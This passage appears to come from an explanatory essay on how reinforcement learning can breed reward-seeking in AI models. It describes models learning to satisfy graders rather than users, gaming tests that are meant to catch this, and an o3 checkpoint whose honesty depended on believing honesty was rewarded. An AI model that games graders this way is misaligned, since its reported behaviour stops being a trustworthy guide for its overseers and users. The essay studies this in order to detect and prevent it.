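*Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model of training, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

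A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy makes it 1% stronger. After 1,000 rounds of a single task, a strategy that works only on that task and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards would both be about 21,000 times as strong. If the 1,000 rounds are instead divided equally among 100 tasks, each specialised strategy is rewarded only ten times and becomes about 10% stronger, while the general strategy is still rewarded 1,000 times and becomes about 21,000 times as strong.

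This assumes that the model uses both strategies equally often. In practice, a strategy it rarely uses gets little reinforcement. In the toy model, reward-seeking can still become the dominant strategy from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough, but a lower starting probability requires more variety. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises the starting point and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect.

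Turner suggested in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, but noted that it would favour doing the rewarded activities just as strongly. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so the variety of tasks alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking would beat it. Errors in grading could favour reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader gets more reward than one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

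### Choosing a reward for the disposition it leaves

Under Sorg's equation, two rewards tie if they lead to the same behaviour while the designer is scoring it, even if the networks they train would behave differently later. In the two-state example, one network might have learned a habit of going to M and finishing, while another has learned to work out what earns reward but has not yet found that it could go back. Both score 2.0 for the designer. If the second network becomes better at reasoning, it may start moving back and forth between the states, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

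A designer who chooses a reward for its effects should therefore test the trained model in situations where the reward and the objective conflict. Ordinary tests may not be enough, because a reward-seeking model will try to satisfy whoever is grading the test. Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. Designers could also compare candidate rewards by both task score and grader gap.

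OpenAI has tried to train models for particular traits, using reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that put honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. Such training could make a model honest, or it could teach the model that graders reward honesty. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a high honesty score wouldn't show which of these had happened.
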